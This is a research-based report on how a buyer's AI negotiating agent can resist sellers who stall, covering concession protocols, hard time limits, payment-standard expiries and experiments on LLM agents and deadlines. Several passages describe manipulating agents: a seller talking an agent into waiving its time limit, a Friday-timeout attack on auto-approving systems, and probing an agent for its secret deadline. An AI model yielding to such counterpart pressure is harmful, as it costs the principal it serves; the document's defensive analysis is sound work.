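A seller may also start out sincere and begin to stall when another customer appears. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining program that handles changing behaviour by limiting how much any one observation can alter its estimate. A similar limit would keep the car buyer from overreacting to one slow reply, but the buyer would also take longer to recognise a staller.

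Language models aren't necessarily good at such estimates. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) used conversations in which two people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. At each turn, an AI system estimated which of six possible orders of priority the other person had. Giving all six orders equal probability produces an error score of 0.139. A model with 70 billion parameters did worse, at 0.194. A much smaller model scored 0.085 when it only judged how well the conversation fitted each order and separate software updated the probabilities.

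The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large model, because Cui and Lin derived its probabilities from only five answers, so they are crude. But the two also found that judging each message separately gave worse estimates than assigning equal probabilities, while judging the whole conversation worked well. An agent looking for a staller should probably judge the whole conversation too.

Zhang and colleagues also asked agents in their benchmark to estimate the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. The leading models' estimates differed in accuracy. The agents weren't asked to judge whether the counterpart wants a deal at all, which is what the car buyer most needs to know.

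### How small concessions keep hope alive

A staller can raise the agent's odds that he is honest by making small concessions. In the car example, each hour without a deal multiplies those odds by 0.82. Suppose the agent thinks an honest seller has a 61 per cent chance of improving his offer in any given hour, and a staller 50 per cent. Each improvement then multiplies the odds by 1.22, which almost exactly cancels the effect of an hour without a deal. A staller who makes one improvement an hour can hold the odds near 4 to 1 for as long as he likes.

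Showing progress may cost a stalling seller very little. If he raises the saving he offers by £10 an hour, it reaches £240 after a day, which the buyer won't accept while she can still save £400 elsewhere. Once that alternative has gone, an opportunist who would have given her £100 has to give her £240, so his show of progress has cost him £140. If he instead offers £100 and then adds £50, then £25, halving the increase each time, he can go on forever without reaching £200. A blocker with no car to sell loses nothing unless his offers are binding.

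The agent could count only improvements of at least £50. A seller who made one every hour would reach £400 after eight hours, and would then have to beat the buyer's alternative or stop. But an honest seller who concedes late would fail this test in the first hour.

### Rules that require concessions

A negotiation *protocol* is a set of rules about the moves each side may make. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a well-known one for two agents. Both agents make proposals at the same time in each round. After the first round, each must either make a proposal that is better for the other agent than its last one or repeat its last one. They reach a deal when one agent finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks fail.

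The number of possible deals is finite and neither side can take back a concession, so the talks must end. If the seller stops conceding, the buyer's agent can also end them by repeating its proposal. However, a seller who concedes £1 an hour could keep the talks going for nearly six weeks before reaching £1,000.

The guarantee also fails if one side doesn't answer. Endriss suggests a deadline for each move, such as one minute, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

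Honest negotiators can look like stallers if they are not allowed to withdraw offers. Freight brokers' target prices may change during the talks, as they did in 2026 when diesel futures rose 14 per cent in one day after shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. Nguyen and colleagues' program never withdraws an offer, so if it has already offered more than its new target, it repeats that offer. This happened in 3.2 per cent of its negotiations, and only 30 per cent of those ended in a deal, compared with 65 per cent overall.

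### Now or Never

The monotonic concession protocol controls the direction of each offer. *Now or Never* (Mancini, 2015) proposes a rule that also makes each party give up the deals it ignores. Mancini designed the rule for agents that know nothing about each other and can't tell whether the other side is wasting time.

The rule assumes that someone who would accept two similar deals will probably accept the deals in between. If Bob can meet for 40 minutes at 9:00 on Monday or for 20 minutes at 9:30, he can probably also manage 30 minutes at 9:15. So when one party proposes several deals, the other must either propose or accept something in the range those deals span now, or never propose anything in that range again.

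In Mancini's example, Alice negotiates with her supervisor, Bob, over the start time and length of a meeting. She usually wants 30 to 60 minutes. If she has to wait until Wednesday, she wants 60 to 75, because she will have new material to show by then. Bob has constraints that she doesn't know. Each can propose up to two deals at a time.

1. Alice proposes two deals. Bob must now respond within the range between them or give it up.
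2. Bob proposes two deals outside that range. He may dislike everything in it or just be hoping for something better, but either way he can't return to it.
3. Alice finds a deal between Bob's two that suits her, and proposes it in the hope of settling immediately. She also adds another deal of her own.
4. Bob has now seen four deals from Alice. On a chart of start times and durations, these four points mark out several areas. If he rejects her latest proposals, he must propose something inside one of the areas or give them all up.

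The rule makes an exception in step 4 for an area containing a deal that Bob offered and Alice refused. Her refusal suggests a gap in what she would accept, so Bob has less reason to think she would accept every deal in that area.

Neither party can reopen an area it has given up, so the set of possible deals can only shrink. Eventually, everything Alice would accept may lie in areas that she or Bob has given up. If she doesn't want his latest offer either, no later agreement is possible and she can leave. She can work this out from the messages and her own requirements, without trusting Bob.

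Mancini also designed a strategy that guarantees Alice gets this far in a finite number of steps. Alice starts with the deals she likes best and gradually lowers her standards until she will take anything acceptable. She proposes deals at the corners of the remaining areas, so Bob must respond to those areas or lose them. When she runs out of corners, she sends empty proposals until Bob either makes an acceptable offer or has given up the remaining areas.

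In the car example, the buyer would accept any saving between £400 and £1,000. If her agent proposes both figures at once, the seller must offer something in that range or give up every deal in it. The agent can then leave after a single evasive reply. But an honest seller would probably accept the £400 proposal, leaving the buyer no better off than with her alternative. If the agent instead starts with £1,000 and £900 and works down, it reveals less about her limit but takes more rounds.

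Mancini calls an agent "obstructionist" if it passes over deals it could accept, and intends the lost opportunities to deter this. A seller who wants a sale on reasonable terms therefore has a reason to stop delaying. A blocker doesn't mind losing deals it never wanted, so the rule can't make it cooperate, but the other side can still use the rule to decide when to leave.

The rule counts steps rather than hours. If each of the seller's replies takes two hours, a 30-step negotiation lasts about 30 hours, and the buyer's average loss on her £400 alternative is £311. Like the monotonic concession protocol, Now or Never needs a time limit for each reply.

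### What Mancini tested

Mancini ran 100 randomly generated negotiations with three variables each. About 44 per cent had a deal that both sides could accept. The agents usually finished in 20 to 30 steps and under five minutes, and found a deal in over 95 per cent of the cases where one existed.

Six hand-designed scenarios were more demanding. The reported runs took between 20 and 513 steps, and between about a second and 47 minutes of computing. In one run, two stubborn agents failed to agree on renting a summer house after 417 steps, although a suitable deal existed. When one of them was more flexible, they agreed after 347 steps. If each step took an hour, even the successful negotiation would last about two weeks.

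In every test, two identical agents played each other and both obeyed the rule, so no staller took part. The tests show that software can apply the rule quickly and usually find a deal, but the claim that the rule protects against stalling rests on Mancini's mathematical argument. The failed summer-house negotiation shows that the rule can end talks between two parties who could have agreed. Mancini's guarantee that no deal was possible when talks fail applies only if neither side was obstructionist.

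A simpler approach is for each side to state what it can't accept. In *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) let agents attach such a constraint to a counteroffer. For example, if a car seller can't deliver in May and the buyer can't wait until June, both can stop immediately. In simulations, stating constraints saved an average of 75 messages per negotiation, though the median saving was only 8. Both sides always used the same strategy and stated their constraints truthfully, but a staller could withhold the constraint that makes a deal impossible.

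### False alarms and missed stallers

An agent that leaves early escapes more stallers in time but abandons more honest sellers. The table assumes, as before, that 80 per cent of sellers are honest and that honest sellers agree at a rate of 0.2 per hour.

| Agent leaves after | Honest sellers it abandons | Departures that are false alarms | Average loss with a staller |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 hours | 55% | 69% | £56 |
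| 7 hours | 25% | 50% | £118 |
| 12 hours | 9% | 27% | £180 |
| 24 hours | 1% | 3% | £280 |

A false alarm costs the buyer £200 if she can still take the £400 offer instead of the £600 one. If the £400 offer has gone too, she loses the whole £600.

When stallers are rare, a larger share of the sellers the agent abandons are honest. If only 5 per cent of sellers stall, about 82 per cent of the sellers it leaves after seven hours are honest, so it would be unfair to report every abandoned seller to a marketplace as a suspected staller.

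The agent can protect the buyer without identifying stallers, because she can also lose the alternative while waiting for an honest counterpart. The agent only has to decide whether waiting longer is worthwhile, given what the alternative is worth and how soon it may disappear.

Some counterparts that seem immovable will give way under pressure. In one of Liu's tests, companies' agents falsely said that an offer was final and that the customer couldn't take the matter any higher. Agents representing other people bluffed about a final offer but gave way after two firm rejections. Against these tactics, the models reached the right outcome without breaching a duty to the principal 29 per cent of the time on average, down from 38 per cent. When a company stonewalled, they took the matter higher only 56 per cent of the time. Before giving up, an agent could reject the offer firmly or ask for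 a manager, as long as the alternative will still be available when the reply comes.

### Applying the rules to AI agents that write freely

A program can check a rule about concessions only if it can tell what each side has offered. The large model in Cui and Lin's experiment produced ordinary text with no structured offer in 375 of 1,054 turns. A staller could exploit this by writing that it "might get close to £500", which sounds like a concession but gives the buyer nothing to accept.

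Honest AI agents may also break the rules by accident. Nguyen and colleagues let a small language model act as the freight broker and set its own prices. It went back on an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average. The researchers deliberately did not tell it to avoid this, so a clear instruction might help. An agent that treated every such reversal as bad faith would wrongly suspect many honest counterparts that lacked this instruction.

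One solution is to send offers as structured data, separately from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark does this and also forbids agents from withdrawing concessions. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a formula sets the prices, and an optional language model only translates them into messages. This system reached deals about as often as the language model broker and saved more money. The formula also doesn't use the other side's messages as input, so a haulier can't get a better price by being persuasive.

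For the car buyer, the agent's software could count only formal offers as progress and ignore promises. But it would then also ignore useful explanations from honest sellers, such as a note that the service records will arrive on Tuesday. The agent could ask a seller who says this for a formal offer that depends on the records, which an honest seller should be able to make.

The software should probably apply the exit rule as well. Cui and Lin trained a small model to state its beliefs before acting. The model correctly identified the other person's priorities in 116 of the decisions they examined, but in 67 of these it did not take the action that their planning software recommended based on those beliefs. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action in their car negotiations.

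Now or Never also works only if both sides accept it, and a private seller answering emails has no reason to. The buyer's agent could keep its own record of the deals the buyer has passed over, but the buyer could still return to them, so the record wouldn't prove that no deal was left. A marketplace could guarantee that none was left by refusing any offer that breaks the rule.

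## How do hard time limits work, and how long should they be?

A hard time limit can protect the buyer without anyone having to decide whether the seller is honest. When the time runs out, her agent leaves the negotiation and returns to the best offer still open.

Researchers who build negotiating programs often set deadlines for reasons other than preventing stalling attacks. In *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022) impose one because, without it, the talks might go on forever and an agent could make a huge number of proposals just to learn what the other side wants. In their model, an agent that reaches the deadline without a deal gets a fixed fallback value.

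The car buyer's fallback may disappear before the deadline, so she needs a time limit that is short as well as firm. The agencies in Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv's experiment had a firm limit, but their fallback was worth nothing by the time the limit ended the talks.

### What a limit can count

| Limit | Stalling it stops | Stalling it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on rounds | Endless haggling over tiny concessions | Long waits between replies |
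| Timeout on each reply | Silence | Prompt messages with no substance |
| Clock on the session | Any delay beyond the end of the session | A new session with the same seller or an ally |
| Expiry date on each offer | Holding the buyer's offer in reserve | Further talks after the offer lapses |
| Total budget for a counterpart or purchase | Reopened talks, and sellers who take turns | Delay within the budget |

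A cap on rounds and a timeout on replies work better together. If the seller can send ten replies and has an hour for each, he can take at most ten hours. A session clock limits the total time more simply.

An expiry time protects whoever makes the offer. Suppose the buyer's agent offers the first seller a price that would save the buyer £500. Without an expiry time, the seller can keep the offer in reserve while he looks for someone who will pay more, much as Alice could wait before completing her atomic swap. A one-hour limit restricts how long he can do this.

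A total time budget can cover one counterpart or the whole purchase. A budget for one counterpart stops a seller from getting more time by reopening talks after they close. But a dealer can still stall by sending ten seemingly independent sellers one after another, and only a budget for the whole purchase prevents that.

### Who enforces the limit

A time limit is weakest when it is placed in the agent's instructions, because the seller can persuade the agent to waive it. If the agent is instructed to leave after seven hours, the seller can claim that his manager is about to approve the price and ask for one more hour. The agent may then compare waiting another hour with leaving now, and repeating that comparison can keep it waiting all day.

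A language model does nothing until a program calls it, so an agent that runs only when a message arrives can't notice that the other side hasn't replied. Something other than the agent has to track the time.

Ordinary code around the agent can enforce a hard time limit. It starts a timer when the session opens and stops passing messages between the agent and the seller when the timer runs out. JumpCloud's *What Are Time-boxed Negotiation Handlers?* (2026) describes a timer of this kind, which neither agent can pause or extend, and a preset fallback that takes over when it expires. The page, a software vendor's glossary entry with no test results, also recommends reducing the agents' computing budget as the deadline approaches. This could hurt the buyer, because a sincere seller may make his best offer just before the deadline, when her agent would be least able to assess it.

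The buyer doesn't need the seller's consent to leave, so her own software can end the session. A protocol or marketplace can also reject the seller's late offers and hold both sides to the same deadline. A marketplace that checks identities might detect that ten sellers belong to one dealer, which the buyer's software probably couldn't do.

The buyer should be able to change the limit, but preferably not during the session, when the seller's excuses could reach her through the agent. If she wants to give him more time, she can start a new session that counts towards the same total budget.

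### Deadlines in agent protocols

Agent protocols have included deadlines for decades. In the contract net protocol, a standard published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), one agent invites others to bid for a task and sets a deadline for replies. Each recipient either refuses or makes a binding proposal, and after the deadline the first agent can accept one proposal, several or none. Late proposals are rejected automatically, with lateness given as the reason. According to the standard, without a deadline, a recipient that never replied could keep the first agent waiting indefinitely.

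This deadline covers only one round of bidding. FIPA's iterated version lets the first agent reject the bids and ask for better ones any number of times, so the buyer's agent would still need a time limit for the whole session.

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) applies similar rules to an exchange where personal AI agents could negotiate with each other. Invitations to bid have deadlines, and counteroffers can state how long they remain valid. All messages pass through gateways that enforce such rules. In the longest test, 12 agents ran for 12 hours and completed all 806 valid rounds. The agents were simple scripted programs rather than language models, and none was trying to stall. The test therefore shows that the exchange can run steadily, but not that it can handle a staller.

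*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds negotiation rules to two protocols: Google's A2A, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks, and Anthropic's MCP, which connects agents to tools. Under these rules, every offer states a deadline that is set when the task begins and can't change. A program between the two agents checks each message and sends back any offer that arrives after the deadline.

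However, this deadline limits the number of turns, not the time they take. A seller who takes a day over each of his four turns can make an eight-turn session last four days. The tests also provide little evidence about stalling, because both agents wanted a deal. Two small Llama models reached agreement in every bargaining session under the structured rules, whether or not the checking program was running.

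### Why timeouts guarantee an end

Chebolu, Mallick and Rana (2026), in *SPEAR*, use timeouts to argue that negotiations between their agents must end. The agents work as a team to check blockchain programs for security flaws, and they negotiate over which program to examine next. The argument has three parts:

1. Each type of negotiation has a timeout of between 10 and 30 seconds. Negotiations over priorities also have a history limit of five, to prevent endless loops.
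2. When the time runs out, a timeout event ends the wait. No agent can then block another indefinitely, even if several are waiting for each other in a circle.
3. A single negotiation therefore ends within 30 seconds, and a nested one within 45. If the agents still disagree about priorities, a coordinating agent takes over.

This argument doesn't depend on the agents trying to agree, so it should also hold for a staller who can't interfere with the timer. But Chebolu and colleagues only sketch the proof, and they tested the system with cooperative agents.

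The guarantee applies to each negotiation separately. SPEAR's agents can start a new negotiation after an old one ends, which is part of the argument that the system never gets stuck. In a market, a staller could also keep starting new negotiations, so the buyer would still need a limit across all of them.

### What payment standards limit

Current payment standards for AI agents also set expiry times, but these mostly apply to checkouts, prices and permission to pay. They don't limit the haggling beforehand.

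The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a common format for purchases through agents. According to UCP's *Schema Reference*, a checkout session expires after six hours unless the merchant sets a different time. Amazon uses the same default for purchases through its Alexa+ assistant. Six hours in an exclusive session would cost the car buyer £104 on average. UCP has no field her agent could use to request a shorter time. A shopping cart, the stage before checkout, doesn't have to have an expiry time.

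Other standards limit what an agent can spend. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes a payment permission that is limited to one merchant and one checkout session and has a maximum amount and an expiry time. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the resulting payment token works only once. In x402, another payment system, the seller states how many seconds a price quote is valid. An example from Fireblocks uses 300 seconds.

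AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a buyer sign an "open mandate", which allows her agent to buy within set limits when she isn't present. AP2 recommends making the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also requires deterministic code to check mandates, so a merchant can't persuade a language model to skip the check.

One of AP2's rules could help a staller. After an agent presents an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a rejection of the first. The rule is meant to prevent the agent from using one mandate for several purchases. But the specification sets no deadline for the merchant's answer, and the rule makes no exception for expired mandates. If the agent follows the rule literally, a merchant who never answers could stop it from using an open mandate anywhere else. The buyer could still approve another purchase herself.

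### What happens when the time runs out

When the session reaches its limit, the software around the buyer's agent should take these steps:

1. Close the session without accepting anything.
2. Refuse any request for more time.
3. Withdraw the agent's remaining offers and release anything it has reserved.
4. Take the best alternative still open.
5. Send the buyer a record of what happened.

Automatic acceptance would reward stalling, because a seller could wait until the last minute and then send a bad offer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar attack on companies whose systems approve a request if nobody answers in time. An attacker submits a request on Friday with a two-hour timeout, and the system carries it out before anyone reviews it on Monday. The paper recommends that such systems reject unanswered requests by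 default.

Refusing extensions gives an honest seller a reason to make his real offer on time. If the software sometimes allowed another hour, a staller would ask for one.

It is easy to forget to put a time limit on the agent's own offers. If one remains open, the first seller might accept it an hour after the agent has bought the second car. The simplest precaution is to make every offer expire by the end of the session.

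Ending the session shouldn't depend on the seller's cooperation. Under FIPA's cancellation procedure, the other agent replies either that the interaction has ended or that the cancellation failed. The buyer's software should close its side even if the cancellation fails or no reply comes. Any money or goods reserved during the session may need to be released separately. Amazon tells merchants that expiry cleans up a checkout session automatically if they haven't held stock or pre-authorised a payment. The buyer's agent could avoid having to release money by refusing to reserve any until the seller makes a binding offer.

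The agent needs the buyer's permission in advance to switch quickly to the second car. If it has to wait for her to wake up and approve the purchase, someone else may buy the car first. Her payment authorisation must also outlast the session, or the agent will have no way to pay the second seller. If the second car has gone, she can decide whether to try the first seller again.

The record should list the session's start and end times, any binding offers, and what happened to the alternative. The checking program that Albayaydh and Zhao designed logs every message, so it could supply most of this. AP2's signed receipts can also be evidence in a dispute, but a seller who never reaches checkout leaves no receipt. The record should give the reason for leaving as "time limit reached", without accusing the seller of stalling, since the seller may well be honest.

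### How long should a session last?

The length of the time limit can be worked out by comparing what the agent expects to gain and lose by staying a little longer. As in the loss formula, A is the value of the alternative and m is the hourly rate at which it disappears. B is the value of the deal under discussion, q is the hourly rate at which an honest counterpart agrees, and h is the current chance that this counterpart is honest.

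In the next minute, the chance of a deal is about h·q/60, and a deal would gain the buyer B − A. The chance of losing the alternative is about m/60, which would cost her A. Staying is therefore worthwhile while

h·q·(B − A) > m·A

In the car example, B is £600, A is £400, q is 0.2 and m is 0.05. Each hour of staying gains the buyer £40 × h on average and costs her £20, so the agent should leave when h falls to one half. If 80 per cent of sellers are honest at the start, this happens after about 6.9 hours without a deal.

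In this model, h only falls while the talks continue, so once staying is no longer worthwhile, it never will be again. The software can therefore calculate the limit before the session and keep to it. A fixed limit also prevents a staller from extending the talks with small concessions, which could keep h high if the agent recalculated it every hour.

The exact limit matters less than having one. If the buyer accepts the second offer immediately, she saves £400. On the same assumptions, these are her average savings if she talks to the first seller before falling back on that offer:

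| Limit on the session | Average saving |
|---|---:|
| 3 hours | £423 |
| 7 hours | £429 |
| 12 hours | £425 |
| 24 hours | £408 |
| No limit | £384 |

Mistakes about the seller can matter more. If honest sellers agree at half the assumed rate, a seven-hour session is worth only £376, and the buyer would do better to take the second offer immediately. The best limit also changes with the other assumptions:

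| Change from the original example | Best limit |
|---|---:|
| None | 6.9 hours |
| 95% of sellers are honest | 14.7 hours |
| Alternative disappears at 0.02 per hour | 13.9 hours |
| Alternative disappears at 0.10 per hour | Don't start |
| First seller's deal is worth £800 | 12.4 hours |
| First seller's deal is worth £500 | Don't start |

The advice not to start applies only to an exclusive session. If the agent can talk to the first seller without risking the second offer, it has little reason not to try.

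The calculation assumes that the talks are worth nothing once the alternative has gone. This makes the limit cautious, because an honest seller might still agree to the £600 saving. If he always did, the agent could stay until h fell to about 0.29, which takes 11.5 hours. But a seller who realises that the buyer has no other offer may agree to a much smaller saving, so the shorter limit is safer.

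If the second seller guarantees his offer until a fixed time, the agent doesn't need the formula. It should leave the first negotiation with just enough time to accept the offer and arrange payment.

The formula also covers only one seller. If the second offer is still open after seven hours, the formula would allow another seven-hour session with any new seller who seems 80 per cent likely to be honest. That makes sense if the sellers are independent, but not if one dealer controls them all. The buyer can limit the total time for the whole purchase by deciding how much she is willing to lose. Under the earlier loss formula, keeping the average loss to £150 allows 9.4 hours of exclusive talks in total. After one seven-hour session, her agent would have 2.4 hours left for all other sellers.

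## What do hard time limits cost, and what do they miss?

A hard time limit ends talks with honest sellers as well as stallers. In the car example, the best limit is 6.9 hours, and about 25 per cent of honest sellers won't have agreed by then. Since 80 per cent of sellers are honest, in about one session in five the agent leaves a seller who would have sold.

Leaving an honest seller too soon costs the buyer only £80 on average, if the talks are worth nothing once the £400 offer disappears, as in the original calculation. He has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing before then, which makes staying with him worth £480 on average. With the limit rounded to seven hours, these early exits cost her about £11 per session, averaged over all sellers, and escaping from stallers saves her £56, so she ends up £45 better off than with no limit.

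This calculation assumes that her agent uses the seven hours sensibly, which some AI agents don't.

### Agents that lose track of time

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of AI agents a real-time deadline. One agent played a hiring manager and the other a job candidate, and they negotiated seven terms, including salary, location and start date. Each had a private table listing the points each option was worth. Either could leave for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

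The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The clock counted the models' response time, plus the time a person would need to speak each message at 150 words a minute. A 93-word message, the average length in some of the talks, therefore used 37 seconds on top of the response time.

Some pairs were told the limit only once, at the start. Others were also given the number of seconds left with every message. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the first group closed 12 of 300 deals (4 per cent) and the second closed 97 of 300 (32 per cent). The offers were about equally good in both groups, but the odds that an agent accepted one were more than six times as high when it had the remaining time. The share of deals closed rose most under the longest limit, from 11 to 56 per cent.

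The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent of talks when the researchers replaced the clock with a cap of five to nine messages. Five messages were therefore enough for a deal, yet the pairs told the time limit only once exchanged 6.7 on average and nearly always failed to agree. Sehgal and colleagues don't treat this as an exact comparison, because agents with a message cap don't have to judge how long each message takes.

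Other models varied widely:

| Share of talks that ended in a deal | Limit stated once | Time left shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% |
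| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the low scores also have little to do with awareness of time, because GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent so long reasoning that each pair exchanged only two or three messages.

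The problem shrinks when the time limit is longer. With a 30-second limit and no speaking delay, showing the time raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate from 1 to 84 per cent. With limits of 120 seconds or more, nearly all pairs agreed whether or not they saw the time.

In another test, each message carried a short warning that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this warning than with the countdown, although the warning didn't include the time left. The agents seem to have needed a prompt to act more than they needed to know exactly how much time remained.

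In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two other explanations on three of the models. One was that the agents had forgotten the time limit, so the researchers repeated the original figure at every turn. This raised the deal closure rate from 40 to 47 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini. Showing the agents the time left worked much better for all three models.

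The agents may not have thought to keep track of time, so the researchers also told them to estimate, before each reply, how much was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate rose from 2 to 36 per cent, higher than the 24 per cent it reached with a countdown. GPT-4.1's rose from 43 to 56 per cent, but reached 70 with a countdown. GPT-5-mini's fell slightly. Without the speaking delay, estimating the time cut GPT-5-mini's closure rate from between 95 and 98 per cent to between 21 and 60.

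Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain these differences between models. They tested no people, so it isn't clear whether humans would do better when they hear a deadline only once. A second negotiation, over hiring an animator, showed a similar pattern, but too few pairs reached agreement for it to add much evidence. The models are also old, and both agents were always trying to reach a deal.

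The software that enforces the limit should also keep the agent aware of it, and developers should test the form of the reminder on the model they use. This matters most when there is time for only a few messages. Seven hours is plenty if the car seller replies within minutes, but if each reply takes an hour, the agents can exchange only about seven messages, roughly as many as GPT-5.1-chat-latest managed in the experiment.

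A reminder that makes an agent more willing to accept offers could also make it accept a bad one. The software should therefore block any deal worse than the alternative while the alternative is still open.

### Taking the first offer

Haste can make a person miss a better offer, just as stalling can. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and paid for one of their proposals. Every model tested strongly preferred the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever. The researchers reported that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

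In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 was the least likely to take the first one. When hiring contractors, it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent.

These figures measure haste but not the harm it does. An agent lost nothing by taking the first proposal if the proposals were equally good, as the businesses were in a companion test of list order. Another of the experiments gives better evidence. When the customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, then accept their poor proposals because they arrive early.

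Later studies suggest that agents still favour the first option, though this depends on how offers reach them. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) showed 28 models pairs of hotels side by side. Only five, all fairly small, nearly always booked whichever hotel came first, and the other 23 compared prices and quality. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shopping agents.

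In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a negotiation with a limit. A seller's agent had seven messages to divide among three buyers, with at most three for each. GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning, wrote to nearly every buyer, but only 38 per cent of its deals were with the buyer who could pay the most, barely better than choosing at random.

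The researchers also trained a much smaller model on this task, rewarding it only for profit. It sold to the best buyer in 99.5 per cent of its deals and kept 70 per cent of the possible profit on them, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.1. With five buyers and less familiar conditions, it sold to the best buyer in only 71 per cent of its deals, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-5.1. Agents can therefore learn to be patient within a strict limit, but an agent that contacts every buyer won't necessarily be patient.

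In the car example, suppose the opportunist offers a £100 saving straight away and the agent accepts it an hour before the second seller offers £400. The buyer loses £300, the same as if the opportunist had stalled until the second offer was gone. The loss is smaller if the £400 offer is already available and the agent accepts it immediately. Compared with a seven-hour limit, the buyer then saves £29 less on average, while talking without any limit saves her £45 less.

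Software could set an earliest time for accepting an offer as well as a latest one. Sellers could get around the earliest time by making every offer expire within minutes, so the rule would need an exception for good offers that are about to expire.

### Stalling inside the limit

The first seller can stall for almost seven hours and then make a poor offer. The limit only caps the buyer's average loss at £118.

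A short delay might also help a seller directly. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* describes experiments by Desai and Jindal in which people became more likely to buy, and were sometimes willing to pay more, after the seller unexpectedly kept them waiting. AI agents may not react the same way.

Deadlines can even cause stalling. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models two parties choosing between two options, such as rival technical standards. Each party gets a private benefit if its own option is chosen, and only that party knows whether the option is good. Delay hurts both parties, and if they reach the deadline without agreeing, a coin toss decides between the options.

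At first, a party with a poor option may concede at any moment. Once the deadline is close enough, it stops conceding, because the remaining wait is short enough to be worth the chance that the other side will concede. It then either concedes at the last moment, which Damiano and colleagues call stalling, or never concedes, which they call deadlock. Neither party is acting in bad faith in either case.

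An unpredictable deadline might prevent some of this. Damiano and colleagues cite a result by Yildiz that overconfident negotiators stop waiting for the deadline if they don't know when it will come. *Bargaining and Deadlines*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a laboratory experiment designed to test the effect of this uncertainty by ending talks either after exactly 90 seconds or at a random moment after that.

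### Exploiting a known deadline

A seller who knows when the buyer's agent will leave can time his last offer to that deadline. He can also refuse all concessions until then, expecting the buyer to give in first, as in Sandholm and Vulkan's theorem on firm deadlines. The obvious defense is to keep the deadline private.

A time limit is hard to keep secret, however. An agent may reveal it if a seller asks how soon it needs to decide. Even if it doesn't, thousands of buyers may use the same software with the same default limit, and a dealer who negotiates with enough of them can work out the limit.

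Keeping a deadline secret can also lose the buyer honest deals. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues that negotiators do better when they disclose when they have to stop. According to Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, this works because the other side then shares the urgency and sees that it could end up without a deal too. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment in which people benefited from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were strong or weak.

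This research needs new replications. The website Many Co-Authors has a page on the source of the data for a related 2008 paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, and it invites authors to explain why they did or didn't retract their work. The advice also suits sincere counterparts best, because an honest seller who learns the deadline may hurry, but a staller can use it to judge how long to keep talking.

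The buyer's agent could instead say only that the talks will end between five and nine hours after they start, and the software would pick the moment at random. An honest seller would know to hurry, but a staller couldn't time his final offer precisely. On the assumptions of the car example, ending at either five or nine hours saves the buyer only about £1 less on average than ending at seven. But a staller can still safely waste the first five hours.

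The software shouldn't tell the agent the chosen moment, because the agent might reveal it. This rules out an exact countdown, but the software could still warn the agent to act urgently from the fifth hour onwards.

### Coming back, or sending a friend

A seller can get around a limit on the time spent with each counterpart by coming back under a new name, which may take almost no effort. In Magentic Marketplace, an agent registers by sending a name and a description of its services.

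A real marketplace could ask sellers to prove who they are. This would make false names harder to use, but it would also put off honest private sellers who don't want to hand over a passport to sell a car. It wouldn't stop a dealer from asking ten friends to register with their own passports.

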